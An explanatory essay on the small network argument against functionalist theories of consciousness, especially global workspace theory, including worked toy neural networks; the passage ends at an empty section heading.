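# The small network argument against functionalist theories of consciousness

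## What do the theories under attack say?

The small network argument is an objection to scientific theories of consciousness. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, claimed that for each leading model of consciousness there is a network of a few model neurons that has every feature the model requires but that hardly anyone would call conscious. If so, those features do not guarantee consciousness and the models leave something out. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, later applied the argument to global workspace theory, one of the field's most influential theories. According to that theory, a system is conscious because of what it does with information, whatever it is made of. The theory is open to the argument because something much smaller than a brain might do the same things with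 information.

### Two senses of "conscious"

The argument is about *phenomenal consciousness*, which means having experiences. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, as when a person tastes coffee or has a toothache. The philosopher Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, admitted that he could not define it without circularity. He thought the best one can do is offer rough synonyms and point to examples such as seeing, hearing, smelling and being in pain.

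Block distinguished this from *access consciousness*. He defined a state as access-conscious when its content is "poised" for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. He did not require the control of speech, because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees could have access-conscious states. In *Some Concepts of Consciousness*, a later and shorter version of the article, he replaced "poised" with "broadcast", a word he took from global workspace theory.

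Experience and access nearly always go together in ordinary life, and they seem to fail together too. Some patients with damage to primary visual cortex have blindsight. They report seeing nothing in part of the visual field, yet some of them can guess reliably whether the experimenter flashed an X or an O there. They appear to have no experience of the X, and they cannot reason from it until they hear their own guess. To separate the two notions, Block imagined a "superblindsighter" who learns to prompt himself to guess, so that he comes to know there is an X without any visual experience of it. He also described the opposite case, in which someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Block's reading, this person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. Neither case settles much, because Block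 did not know whether anyone actually has access without experience, and a reader who doubts that people experience noises they have not noticed will not accept his reading of the drill case.

The distinction matters because even very simple systems can have access. When the philosopher David Chalmers suggested defining access consciousness as direct availability for global control, Block replied that a slug would then qualify, since it too has some machinery for controlling whatever resources it has. Few people would object to the claim that a tiny network makes a signal available to all of its parts, but a theorist who treats that availability as enough for experience would have to accept that the network has experiences.

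### Functionalism

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is what it is because of its causal role, whatever material plays that role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a parallel with a mouse trap, which is a device for catching or killing mice and can be made from wood and a spring, glue and cardboard, or nearly anything else that does the job.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple functionalist account of pain. On this account, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to make a creature anxious, believe that its body is harmed, and want the state to end. It also tends to cause wincing or moaning, unless a stronger desire prevents this. Some kind of nerve activity may play this role in humans, but something else might play it in a Martian made of silicon, and the Martian would still be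 in pain. Philosophers call this multiple realisation.

Functionalism implies that every creature with a state in that role is in pain, and that no other creature is. So a functionalist cannot rule out a candidate because of what it is made of, and can rule one out for being small only if something in the role itself requires size. Functionalists can differ over how much detail the role includes. One may describe it coarsely, as information entering and leaving a central store, and another so finely that only something very like a human brain could fill it. Block rejects functionalism about experience and takes experiential properties to be distinct from any functional property.

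### Global workspace theory

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988, and neuroscientists including Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a version called the global neuronal workspace hypothesis. In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) describe the theory's parts in detail to determine which ones a system must have to be conscious.

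According to the theory, the mind contains many specialised processes, or modules, for tasks such as perception, long-term memory, evaluation and movement. They run unconsciously and in parallel, and together they can handle an enormous amount of information. They all connect to a central store, the workspace, which can handle only a little at a time, so their outputs compete to enter it. Signals that are strong or supported by several modules have an advantage. Theorists call this influence from the modules *bottom-up attention*. The workspace's current contents also affect what enters next, which is called *top-down attention*. A person absorbed in one conversation will still notice an important enough word from another, because a high-priority signal can still enter the workspace.

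In the neuronal version, a content enters the workspace by *ignition*. Activity for that content abruptly becomes self-sustaining, recruits the workspace neurons that code for it and inhibits the rest. Because the process is non-linear, a small difference between two signals can result in one entering the workspace and the other being shut out completely.

Baars held that a content remains stably in the workspace only if the modules that receive it send back positive feedback. He used this to explain why people stop noticing a stimulus once they are used to it. Contents also compete with new material, which displaces those that lose, so the workspace has to maintain its contents actively. It also works on them, for instance by resolving conflicts into one coherent picture. Part of Baars's evidence for this is that a glimpse of the word *dog*, too brief to see consciously, makes *puppy* easier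 to recognise seconds later, but experimenters do not find such an effect for compounds like *potato soup*. This suggests that combining the two meanings requires the workspace.

*Broadcast* comes last. The workspace sends its contents back to the specialised processes, so that memory can store them, speech can report them and planning can use them. On this theory, a content is conscious when it is in the workspace. Workspace theorists have not always made clear which sense of "conscious" they mean. The small network argument depends on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's reading, which treats the theory as a claim about both senses and holds that presence in the workspace is what makes information phenomenally conscious.

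Binocular rivalry shows how the parts of workspace theory work together. An experimenter shows a cat to one eye and a house to the other. The viewer sees only one picture at a time, and the two alternate every few seconds although neither has changed. The unseen picture still has effects, and Doerig and colleagues cite evidence that people can learn about the features of an image that stayed suppressed for a whole experiment. So the brain processes a picture even when the viewer doesn't see it, and processing alone can't explain why the viewer sees one and not the other. Workspace theory explains this naturally. Visual modules process both pictures in parallel, and the two compete for the workspace, which can't hold both because they are incompatible. When the representation of the cat ignites, it shuts out the house and is broadcast to the systems for speech, so the viewer reports a cat.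 When it drops out of the workspace, the representation of the house replaces it.

A similar explanation fits the attentional blink, in which a person who attends to one item fails to see a second that follows very quickly. On this account, the first item is still occupying the workspace when the second arrives.

Which of these parts are essential is less clear. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, if the theory is right, a system is phenomenally conscious just in case it meets four conditions:

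1. It contains a set of modules that process information in parallel.
2. The modules' representations compete to enter a workspace through a bottleneck, and both bottom-up and top-down attention influence who wins.
3. The workspace maintains and manipulates these representations, including in ways that make them more coherent with one another and over time.
4. The workspace broadcasts the results back to sufficiently many of the modules.

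They leave ignition off the list because they take it to be the human brain's way of running the competition, which other systems could run differently. They also leave out a fixed limit on capacity. They imagine a person whose working memory grows from seven items to ten thousand, and judge that this person would still be conscious, and of far more. By contrast, a list that Patrick Butlin and colleagues drew up in 2023 requires both a workspace of limited capacity and broadcast to every module. These differences affect how hard it is for a small system to qualify.

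### Units and recurrent connections

The networks in the argument consist of *units*, often called neurons, though they are far simpler than living cells. A unit receives numbers from other units or from outside, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into its own activity level. With inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the activity is

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

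where f is a fixed rule, for example "1 if the sum exceeds one half, otherwise 0". A positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative weight inhibits it.

In a *feedforward* network, signals travel in one direction only. Herzog and colleagues describe a thermostat as a feedforward network in which a sensory unit drives an output unit that controls the heater. A network is *recurrent* when some path of connections leads from a unit back to itself, and the simplest case they mention is two units that connect to each other. The two kinds of network behave differently after the input stops. Suppose that each connection has weight 1, that f is the rule above, and that unit A receives one brief pulse. In the feedforward pair, A switches on, B switches on a step later, and then both are off. In the recurrent pair, A and B go on activating each other in turn indefinitely, so the network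 keeps a trace of the pulse after it has ended.

Consciousness researchers, including workspace theorists, commonly use small networks like the ones critics draw. Doerig and colleagues reproduce a 2003 network by Hugh Wilson that explains binocular rivalry with six units, though they add that a model of rivalry alone is not a theory of consciousness. In *Ongoing spontaneous activity controls access to consciousness* (2005), the workspace theorists Dehaene and Changeux used what they called a "minimal network" to study why people miss conspicuous but irrelevant stimuli.

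### Three other theories

Victor Lamme's *recurrent processing theory* ties visual experience to recurrent activity in the visual cortex. The first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious, and the viewer becomes conscious of the stimulus when later stages send signals back to earlier ones. The evidence includes experiments in which suppressing the recurrent activity abolished conscious perception.

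According to *higher-order theories*, a mental state is conscious if and only if the person also represents herself as being in that state. On this view, someone may process a red patch without consciously seeing it because she doesn't represent herself as seeing red. Proponents disagree about what counts as such a representation. The most permissive accept any second stage of processing that monitors a first, while the strictest require something like a full thought.

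*Integrated information theory*, which Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, begins with five axioms about what experience is like, such as that it is unified. Its proponents use these axioms to derive Φ, a measure of how much information a system integrates, given the causal connections among its parts. According to the theory, a system is conscious if its Φ is above zero, and more conscious the higher its Φ. Doerig and colleagues hold that a feedforward network always has a Φ of zero and a recurrent network always has a Φ above zero.

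Doerig and colleagues classify recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory as causal structure theories rather than functionalist theories in the sense above, because both make consciousness depend on how a system's parts connect. Two systems can differ in these connections even if they respond identically to every input. The small network argument can still apply to both theories, since a few units may have the required connections.

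### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is *necessary* for something if the thing never occurs without it, and *sufficient* if the thing always occurs with it. Oxygen is necessary for a wood fire but not sufficient, since wood surrounded by air doesn't usually burn. Doerig and colleagues point out that a computer with the right Windows software is sufficient for running Microsoft Word but not necessary, since Word also runs on a Mac. Several conditions may be sufficient only together, as dry wood, oxygen and enough heat are for a fire. Herzog and colleagues suspect that recurrence, attention and complexity are roughly like oxygen in the fire example, necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Their argument therefore does not apply to theorists who claim only that such a feature is necessary.

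Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim only that their four conditions are necessary and sufficient for consciousness given the actual laws of nature. A philosopher who thinks that some other possible world contains zombies, exact physical duplicates of people without any experience, can accept this claim. Small networks threaten it more directly than zombies do, because engineers could build them in this world.

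### Which contents, and which systems?

A theory of consciousness may address either of two questions. One is about contents, meaning which part of the information that a person's brain is processing at a given moment is conscious. Rivalry experiments provide direct evidence on this question because they compare a seen image with an unseen one in the same person. Doerig and colleagues also distinguish contents from a person's overall state, such as being awake or under anaesthesia, but comparing those states still involves a creature that everyone agrees can be conscious.

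The other question is which systems are conscious at all. A good answer to the question about contents may not answer this one. For instance, Rodolfo Llinás and colleagues linked consciousness to rhythmic activity in loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and damage to part of the thalamus can put a person in a coma. But an animal without a thalamus could still have experiences, because some other structure might serve the same function.

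Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the same gap as one between comparisons within an organism and comparisons between organisms. They accept that researchers have used workspace theory mainly to make comparisons within an organism. The small network argument depends on what a theory implies about which systems are conscious, and there is disagreement about whether workspace theory implies anything about this.

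## What is the small network argument?

Herzog and colleagues published the argument in November 2007, in a three-page article in a special issue of the journal *Neural Networks* on the brain and consciousness. Michael Herzog studied perception experimentally at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, Wulfram Gerstner worked there on computer science and neuroscience, and Michael Esfeld was a philosopher at the University of Lausanne. Taylor, Freeman and Cleeremans (2007) introduced the issue, which also included a neural model of consciousness by John Taylor, the kind of work the article criticised.

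The three thought the science of consciousness had produced important results, but that its existing models were incomplete. They distinguished their view from that of philosophers such as Chalmers and Joseph Levine, whom they read as holding that science cannot solve the problem of consciousness even in principle. They offered the argument as a benchmark that any model of consciousness has to meet, and hoped it would be the first of several, because benchmark data sets had given machine learning clear standards.

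The comparison with machine learning is imperfect in one respect. Photographs used to test image recognition come with correct labels, so anyone can count a program's mistakes. Nobody has an independent way to check whether a network of seven neurons is conscious, so the benchmark only works for people who already agree that it isn't.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

The reasoning has the same form whichever theory it targets. Let C be the condition that a theory gives for consciousness, and let N be a small network that someone has designed to meet it. Then these three claims are inconsistent:

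1. C is sufficient for consciousness.
2. N meets C.
3. N is not conscious.

Suppose a theory holds that meeting condition C is sufficient for consciousness. If the theory is right and a small network N meets C, then N is conscious. Herzog and colleagues hold that N meets C but is not conscious, so they conclude that C is not sufficient. The argument is valid, so a defender of the theory has to either deny that N meets C or accept that N is conscious.

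One option is to deny that N meets C. A workspace theorist might say that a few units passing a signal around are not modules or a workspace in the theory's sense. The theorist then has to say what is missing, and the critic can try to add it with a few more units. Even Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who defend a workspace theory, think that a five-neuron system might come close to meeting their four conditions, and that a few more neurons might be enough to meet them completely.

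A defender can instead accept that N is conscious, as Tononi has done for integrated information theory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the theory makes very simple arrangements of logic gates conscious. Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi agreed they are conscious, even when the gates form a plain square grid. Aaronson's networks are simple but can be very large, which suggests that smallness matters to the argument mainly because it guarantees simplicity. Herzog and colleagues knew of this response and thought that it makes the unity of human consciousness hard to explain.

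The remaining option is to give up the claim that C is sufficient. Some theorists never made it, or made it only about humans. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) distinguishes a "cautious" reading of workspace theory, on which a global broadcast network is sufficient in healthy adults, from an "ambitious" one, on which competition and broadcast count as evidence of consciousness more generally. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* gives a reason for caution. Adults can report what they experience, which is good evidence that a healthy human brain with an intact broadcast network is sufficient, but workspace theory does not specify how much of that brain could be removed without losing consciousness.

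Other theorists concede that C is incomplete and look for a further feature X. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that X would have to be something that all humans have and small models lack. That would explain why laboratory work missed X, since comparisons within one person cannot show that a feature matters if it is present in both cases. Once a theorist names X, however, the critic can look for a small network that has both C and X. *Consciousness: Matter or EMF?* calls such additions arbitrary "curve-fitting", meaning that theorists adjust the theory to get the answer they want. That charge is fair only if the theorist has no other reason for including X.

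Herzog and colleagues make both a stronger and a weaker claim about N. Early on, they write that the small network "does not exhibit consciousness". In their summary, they say only that it is a network "to which one would not like to assign consciousness", which is a claim about people's willingness to call it conscious. Under the weaker claim, the theorist must choose between accepting that the network is conscious and adding something to the theory. Most of the article fits this weaker claim, since it discusses both responses in turn.

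Herzog and colleagues called the features in these theories "trivially necessary" and gave recurrence as an example. People often become conscious of a stimulus only several hundred milliseconds after it appears. A single neuron's membrane responds on a much shorter timescale, so the brain needs recurrent connections to retain information about the stimulus until then.

In a footnote they say more precisely that each feature is part of a *minimal sufficient condition*, a set of features that together guarantee consciousness and none of which is redundant. This is weaker than calling the feature necessary. A lit match can belong to such a set for a fire without being necessary, because lightning could start the fire instead. The argument works with either claim, since it requires only that the feature is not enough on its own.

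### The four networks

Herzog and colleagues began with recurrence, which they take Lamme to consider sufficient for consciousness. If it is, any two neurons that connect to each other are conscious. The example exposes a gap in the evidence. The experiments that suppressed recurrent activity support the claim that recurrence is necessary, but they can't show that it is sufficient, because a great deal else was happening in every brain tested. The example applies to Lamme's view only if his condition is recurrence as such. If he means recurrence between areas of visual cortex that are already analysing an image, two neurons on their own don't meet it.

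They next targeted *winner-take-all* competition, in which units inhibit one another until only the one with the strongest input is still active. Suppose three units start with activities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, and at each step every unit loses 30% of the combined activity of the other two, stopping at zero. After one step the activities are 0.61, 0.35 and 0. After four steps only the first unit is active, at about 0.45.

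In Stephen Grossberg's theory, the winner also sends signals back to the units that supplied its input, and the two layers can settle into a stable state of mutual support that he calls *resonance*. Herzog and colleagues count seven neurons for this: three that compete, three that supply input to all the competitors, and one that may be needed to control "vigilance", or how closely the feedback must match the input. They say that such a network can develop resonant states that allow learning, and that it is also enough for the working memory that Taylor linked to consciousness in 1998.

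Grossberg had claimed that all conscious states are resonant states. The seven-neuron example is a counterexample only to the converse, that all resonant states are conscious, and Herzog and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Grossberg had not yet asserted this. The example therefore does not refute his claim, but it does show that the claim leaves open which resonant states are conscious.

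Other researchers had linked consciousness to neurons that fire in synchrony or oscillate together. Herzog and colleagues reply that if this is the main characteristic of consciousness, then three interconnected neurons that fire in synchrony are conscious. They assume that it doesn't matter what the neurons do for the rest of the system. In many synchrony theories it does matter, because synchrony is supposed to *bind* features such as colour and shape into one percept, and three isolated neurons have nothing to bind.

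Doerig and colleagues cite separate evidence against that richer view from experiments on unconscious priming, in which a stimulus that people do not consciously see affects their later responses. The priming can occur at the level of whole objects, which suggests that the brain can bind parts together without consciousness. If so, binding is not sufficient for consciousness either, and this conclusion does not depend on intuitions about whether three neurons could be conscious.

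The last of the opening examples is a thermostat. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë had explained perception as a closed loop of action and information processing, and a thermostat is a classic device with such a loop. Two neurons are enough to build it. The sensory neuron connects one way to the output neuron, and the loop closes through the room, because the heater warms the air that the sensor measures.

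According to Herzog and colleagues, however, O'Regan and Noë thought that consciousness requires attention and planning as well as such a loop. For example, a driver steers automatically most of the time, and becomes conscious of a traffic sign when she has to plan her route. The thermostat therefore counts against a simpler theory than theirs. Herzog and colleagues also address the fuller theory, arguing that attention requires only one extra input from a second group of neurons.

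The four networks have little in common. The thermostat, for example, has no recurrent connections, and a recurrent pair need not involve any competition. This does not weaken the argument, which requires only that some small network meet each theory's condition, not that the same network meet them all.

Herzog and colleagues broaden their claim as the paper goes on. They first claim that there is a small network for "each of the above models", and by the end for "each model of consciousness". In between, they suggest that similar considerations apply to theories that link consciousness to NMDA synapses (connections with a particular type of receptor), to biological tissue itself, or to representations of one's own mental states, but they construct no networks for these theories. Some of these theories are not functionalist, since they treat the material as essential.

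A few examples cannot establish a claim about every theory, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give a reason to expect the pattern to hold for other functionalist theories. Most of these theories describe roles that are elegant enough for a simple system to fill, and simplicity is a virtue in a theory. A theorist can avoid the objection by making the role more complicated, but that makes the theory less attractive in that respect.

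### How the argument differs from claims that everything computes

An older argument against computational accounts of the mind can sound similar. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves through a limited set of states according to fixed rules. John Searle argued in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that, on the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movement in the wall had the same formal structure as the program. If they are right, every object implements whatever computation a theorist identifies with consciousness, and the theory cannot explain what is special about brains.

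Putnam's argument relies on our freedom to choose how we describe an object. Suppose a rock passes through four slightly different physical states, and an automaton alternates between states A and B. If we call the rock's first and third states A and its second and fourth states B, then the rock has gone through the sequence A, B, A, B, just as the automaton does.

A common reply is that this description fits only what actually happened. A real implementation would also have behaved correctly given different input. The rock fails this test because nothing in it corresponds to the automaton's rules for inputs it never received.

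The small networks have real causal structure. In the recurrent pair, activity continues after a brief pulse ends. That activity would never have started without the pulse, and it dies out if someone cuts either connection. An engineer could build this pair and confirm each of these facts. So a functionalist who has answered Putnam and Searle by insisting on real causal structure has not yet answered Herzog and colleagues.

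The argument still leaves some room for describing a network generously. In the thermostat example, "perception" stands for a temperature sensor and "action" for an on–off switch. A defender of O'Regan and Noë could accept that the thermostat is wired this way but deny that these parts amount to perception and action. That dispute is about what C means, and the defender can make progress by stating C more exactly. This would not help against Putnam, whose argument is supposed to work for any finite automaton, however precisely specified.

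### From 2007 to 2020

Taylor responded to the argument the same year in a short commentary. The blog post *The Small Network Argument* (2009) quotes a passage in which he calls the criterion interesting and its result "disturbing", because it makes "a whole raft" of neural models deficient. In his version, a model of consciousness is suspect if it can be shown to work with a relatively small network, "of the order of 10–100 or so" neurons. This limit is higher than the 2007 article needed, since its examples have fewer than ten neurons.

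Taylor's wording also makes it easy to confuse a simplified model of the brain with a small network that meets a theory's condition for consciousness. Scientists often build small models on purpose, and they may let one unit stand for thousands of similar cells. If such a model reproduces human behaviour in an experiment, its builders need not think that a few real neurons would be conscious. The argument works against a theory only if a few units can literally meet that theory's condition.

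Taylor's own model raises the same issue. *CODAM* (Taylor 2007) describes a system that controls attention, with six main modules that handle input, objects, goals, the movement of attention, monitoring and working memory. When the controller moves attention, it also sends a copy of its command to the monitor, and Taylor proposes that this copy is the crucial component in creating consciousness. He deliberately describes the flow of information between modules, not individual neurons or even clusters of them, and says the design could possibly be implemented in a number of ways. At that level of description, nothing obvious rules out a version with very few neurons in each module.

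Global workspace theory was not one of the argument's original targets. The 2007 article does not describe a small network with a workspace. Herzog and colleagues mention "a work space like model" only once, when they explain how O'Regan and Noë brought in attention, and they do not list workspace theory among the other theories that face similar considerations.

The explicit application came in 2020, when Doerig and colleagues made the argument one of four criteria for empirical theories of consciousness:

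- A theory should explain *paradigm cases*, such as visual masking, in which people consciously perceive a stimulus on some occasions and process it unconsciously on others.
- It should answer the *unfolding argument*, according to which any recurrent network has a feedforward equivalent that responds to inputs in the same way, so that no experiment could show that the recurrence matters.
- It should answer the *small and large network arguments* by stating whether tiny networks that meet its conditions are conscious and, if they are, why a brain that contains billions of such networks seems to have a single consciousness.
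- It should answer the *other systems argument* by stating which systems besides awake humans are conscious.

With the unfolding argument, Herzog changed his mind, or at least his emphasis. In 2007 he and his co-authors thought recurrent connections were obviously necessary. In 2020 he and new co-authors argued that a feedforward replacement for part of the visual cortex would leave a patient's behaviour and reports unchanged, so recurrence cannot be necessary to explain the data.

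Doerig and colleagues also made the small network argument more accommodating. A theorist may accept that small networks are conscious if she gives a principled criterion for which ones are. They doubt that anyone can do this on empirical grounds, because there are no paradigm cases for a network of a few units, that is, no experiments that compare its conscious states with its unconscious ones. People who deny that the network is conscious lack the same evidence. Doerig and colleagues describe the article's overall stance as purely empirical, but the judgement that a tiny network has no experiences does not come from an experiment.

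The name has since come to cover related objections. *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* uses it for the objection that integrated information theory attributes consciousness to a photodiode, a thermostat and even a single proton.

Doerig and colleagues reviewed thirteen theories and did not recommend rejecting those that had trouble with a criterion, since simple fixes might exist. Workspace theory does well on three of the four criteria. It explains masking in terms of whether the stimulus enters the workspace. It is not tied to recurrent wiring, because systems can broadcast information in many ways. It also clearly implies that other systems with a global workspace are conscious.

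That last answer exposes the theory to the small network argument. According to Doerig and colleagues, two peripheral neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace meet the theory's conditions. A workspace theorist could avoid this result by limiting the theory to human brains, but then she couldn't use it to tell whether animals or anything else are conscious. Doerig and colleagues think many theories face this trade-off. The more exactly a theorist specifies the mechanism, the easier it is to find a tiny system that has it, but a vaguer description leaves it unclear which other systems are conscious.

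## Can a handful of units form a global workspace?

The second claim of the small network argument is that some small network N meets the theory's condition C. A critic can check this by building and running the network. Critics and defenders have each published a sketch of a tiny workspace, but neither includes weights or a worked example of the network running. Filling in those details shows which conditions a few units can meet easily and which are harder to meet.

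### Two published sketches

In what Doerig and colleagues take to be the simplest version of workspace theory, peripheral neurons project to central neurons, which bind the information together and broadcast it to the entire network. Their example has two peripheral neurons and a small recurrent workspace. They don't say how many neurons the workspace contains, but two that excite each other would be enough, for a total of four.

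A four-neuron network like this does very little. If both peripheral neurons excite both central ones, either signal can start the loop, and the loop's activity is the same whichever signal started it. The "entire network" that receives the broadcast is just the two neurons that sent the signals, and no neuron uses or stores the result. Doerig and colleagues mention winner-take-all competition in their summary of the theory but not in their description of the small network. They also suggest that the immune system has a workspace structure with broadcasting, so they evidently read the theory's conditions loosely.

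Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give a more specific sketch, which uses five neurons. Two sensory neurons respond to different inputs and serve as perceptual modules. Both feed a workspace of two neurons, one that controls ignition and one that handles processing. The processing neuron sends its output to the fifth neuron, which moves a robotic limb, and back to the two sensory neurons. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say only that this system might come close to meeting their conditions.

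One reason for their caution is clear if the processing neuron can only be on or off. Suppose one sensory neuron responds to food and the other to a flame. Whichever wins, the processing neuron switches on and the limb makes the same movement. The processing neuron can broadcast that an input won, but not which one. According to workspace theory, the modules receive the content itself, so that memory can store a flame as a flame.

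A neuron with several levels of activity could carry more information, and Herzog and colleagues allow a model neuron many activity states in another of their examples. Suppose the connections from the food and flame neurons have weights 1 and 2, respectively. A full-strength food signal then gives the processing neuron an activity of 1, and a full-strength flame signal gives it 2. But a half-strength flame signal also gives it 1, so the limb would treat a faint flame as food. Giving each content its own workspace unit is simpler, though it takes one more unit than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini used.

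### A six-unit workspace

The following network is an illustration made for this text. It has two input units, s1 and s2, two workspace units, w1 and w2, and two receivers, one for action and one for memory. (Here w stands for a workspace unit and not for a weight.) The input units take any value, and the workspace units are either on, which counts as 1, or off, which counts as 0. At each step, both workspace units update together:

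w1 turns on if s1 − s2 + 2·w1 − 2·w2 − 0.2 is above zero, and is otherwise off.

w2 turns on if s2 − s1 + 2·w2 − 2·w1 − 0.2 is above zero, and is otherwise off.

Each workspace unit responds to the difference between its own input and the rival input. It also excites itself with a weight of 2 and inhibits the rival unit just as strongly. The 0.2 is a threshold, so an input must exceed the rival input by more than 0.2 to enter an empty workspace.

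| Workspace before | Inputs (s1, s2) | Sum for w1 | Sum for w2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 | w1 turns on |
| Empty | 0.50, 0.45 | −0.15 | −0.25 | Nothing ignites |
| w1 on | 0, 0 | 1.8 | −2.2 | w1 stays on |
| w1 on | 0, 0.9 | 0.9 | −1.3 | w1 stays on and shuts out s2 |
| w1 on | 0, 2.5 | −0.7 | 0.3 | w2 replaces w1 |

The first two rows show a small version of ignition. A lead of 0.3 switches w1 fully on, while a lead of 0.05 has no effect. In the third row, w1 keeps itself on after the stimulus has ended. The fourth row resembles the attentional blink. A signal of 0.9 would easily enter an empty workspace, but it fails while the first content is still there. In the last row, a much stronger signal enters.

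The network has a strict bottleneck, because the two contents can never occupy the workspace together. When the two sums are added, everything except the thresholds cancels. The total is therefore always −0.4, so the two sums can't both be above zero.

The receivers respond differently to the two contents. The action unit computes w1 − w2, so its value is 1 when the first content is in the workspace, −1 when the second is, and 0 when the workspace is empty. These values could make a limb reach out, pull back or stay still. The memory unit adds twice the same difference to its own previous value and keeps only the sign of the total, so it records which content was last in the workspace. If w1 is on and s2 gives a single pulse of 2.0, for example, both sums come to −0.2. The first content then leaves the workspace and the second doesn't enter, but the memory unit still has the value 1.

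The sketch by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini includes feedback, but so far nothing travels back to the input units. We can add feedback by having each input unit gain 0.1 when its own workspace unit is on and lose 0.1 when the rival one is on. Both input units then receive the result of the competition, which also affects what can enter the workspace next. Without feedback, a lasting second signal of 1.9 switches w1 off and takes over one step later. With feedback, the difference between the inputs shrinks to 1.7, which leaves the sum for w1 at 0.1, and the first content stays in the workspace. A second signal of 2.5 still replaces it.

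### How it compares with the theorists' own simulation

Dehaene and Changeux simulated a far more realistic workspace. Their network has four levels of cortical areas, with two rival representations at each level. Each representation is a column of 120 spiking neurons that models a patch of cortex and the connected part of the thalamus. The whole network has 960 neurons.

A single column responds for only about as long as its stimulus lasts. When long-distance connections join the columns, a brief stimulus still causes only a brief pulse, but one that exceeds a critical duration sets off activity at all four levels that typically lasts 200 to 300 milliseconds. This activity inhibits the rival representation and can prevent a second stimulus from setting off similar activity. The long-lasting activity disappears when Dehaene and Changeux disable the connections from higher to lower levels.

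The six-unit network behaves in much the same way. It has a threshold, it keeps its content after the input ends, and it excludes rivals. Removing the connections by which w1 and w2 excite themselves also makes it lose its content as soon as the input ends. With those connections in place, w1 stays on forever, whereas activity in the larger simulation dies down because its neurons tire as they fire. But when Dehaene and Changeux turned this fatigue off, that activity also lasted more or less indefinitely.

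Dehaene and Changeux were looking for dynamic properties that "might be independent of the actual number of neurons", and the six-unit network suggests that the properties listed above are. This makes it hard to use ignition to exclude small networks, because two units with the right connections can produce a simple form of it. A theorist could still require ignition to involve many distant areas, but that would add a requirement about scale.

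The larger simulation does some things that the small one can't. When Dehaene and Changeux showed it an identical 15-millisecond stimulus a hundred times, the stimulus ignited the network on some trials but not others, depending on the network's ongoing activity. At high levels of simulated arousal, one content after another ignited without any stimulus. The six-unit network always responds to the same input in the same way if it starts in the same state, and an empty workspace stays empty until a stimulus arrives. Dehaene and Changeux consider spontaneous activity essential to an organism's autonomy, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not include it among their four conditions, so its absence does not disqualify the network on their account.

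The six-unit network is more complete than Dehaene and Changeux's simulation in one respect, because the simulation has no separate systems for action or memory to receive the winning content. Dehaene and Changeux expect that in a fuller model ignition would spread to more areas and so broadcast the stimulus to many processors. They also say that their model does not capture the increasingly abstract transformations that real cortical areas carry out, or the many states those areas can be in, and the six-unit network lacks these too.

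### The six-neuron model of rivalry

Another comparison is the six-neuron network for binocular rivalry that Doerig and colleagues reproduce. In *Computational evidence for a rivalry hierarchy in vision*, Wilson (2003) asked at what level of the visual system the competition takes place. *Methods to assess binocular rivalry with periodic stimuli* describes his model as having two stages, both of which involve competition. Neurons in the first stage each respond to one eye and prefer one of two striped patterns at right angles. Neurons in the second stage take input from both eyes.

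Wilson needed the second stage to explain why a viewer can go on seeing the same pattern when experimenters flicker the two patterns and repeatedly swap them between the eyes. Competition between the eyes alone can't explain this, since the pattern shown to each eye keeps changing. The model also predicts that changes in what the viewer perceives don't affect the activity of the single-eye neurons in these experiments, but other researchers have found evidence against that. Wilson later suggested that feedback connections from the second stage to the first could account for this evidence.

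Doerig and colleagues do not count the six-neuron model as a model of consciousness, because it explains only rivalry. That is a sensible standard for theories, but we cannot use it to decide whether a particular network is conscious, since a human brain is conscious without being a theory of anything.

The six-unit workspace could also serve as a model of rivalry if its input units tired with use. Suppose the feedback is off, the external signals stay at 0.9 and 0.6, and each input unit loses 0.5 for every step that its content spends in the workspace and regains 0.5 for every step that it doesn't, up to full recovery. The first content then holds the workspace for five steps. After one empty step, the second holds it for four, and then the first returns. The contents keep alternating even though the external signals never change. This account of rivalry is cruder than Wilson's and doesn't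 model the two eyes, but it shows that six units can produce alternation as well as a threshold and something like the attentional blink. Reproducing several of the phenomena that workspace theory explains does not make the network seem any more likely to have experiences.

Wilson's original model is further from being a workspace, because it doesn't send the winning pattern to any units that use it for action or store it in memory. The connections he later proposed would bring it closer, since the second stage would send its result back to the units that supply its input. Adding receivers would take only a few more units.

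Researchers also use very similar wiring for different purposes. According to *Network Symmetry and Binocular Rivalry Experiments*, modellers often represent rivalry with two units that inhibit each other. Wilson's more general networks, in which several sets of units compete, began as a model of deliberate decision-making, and the article relates them to brain processes that Dehaene and others have connected with consciousness. A later chapter by Wilson, *Binocular rivalry*, challenges the idea that rivalry can reveal the neural basis of conscious vision, partly because rivalry must occur at several levels of the visual system. Since models of several processes involve competition between units, a workspace theorist has good reason to require more than competition in a global workspace.

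### Does the network meet the four conditions?

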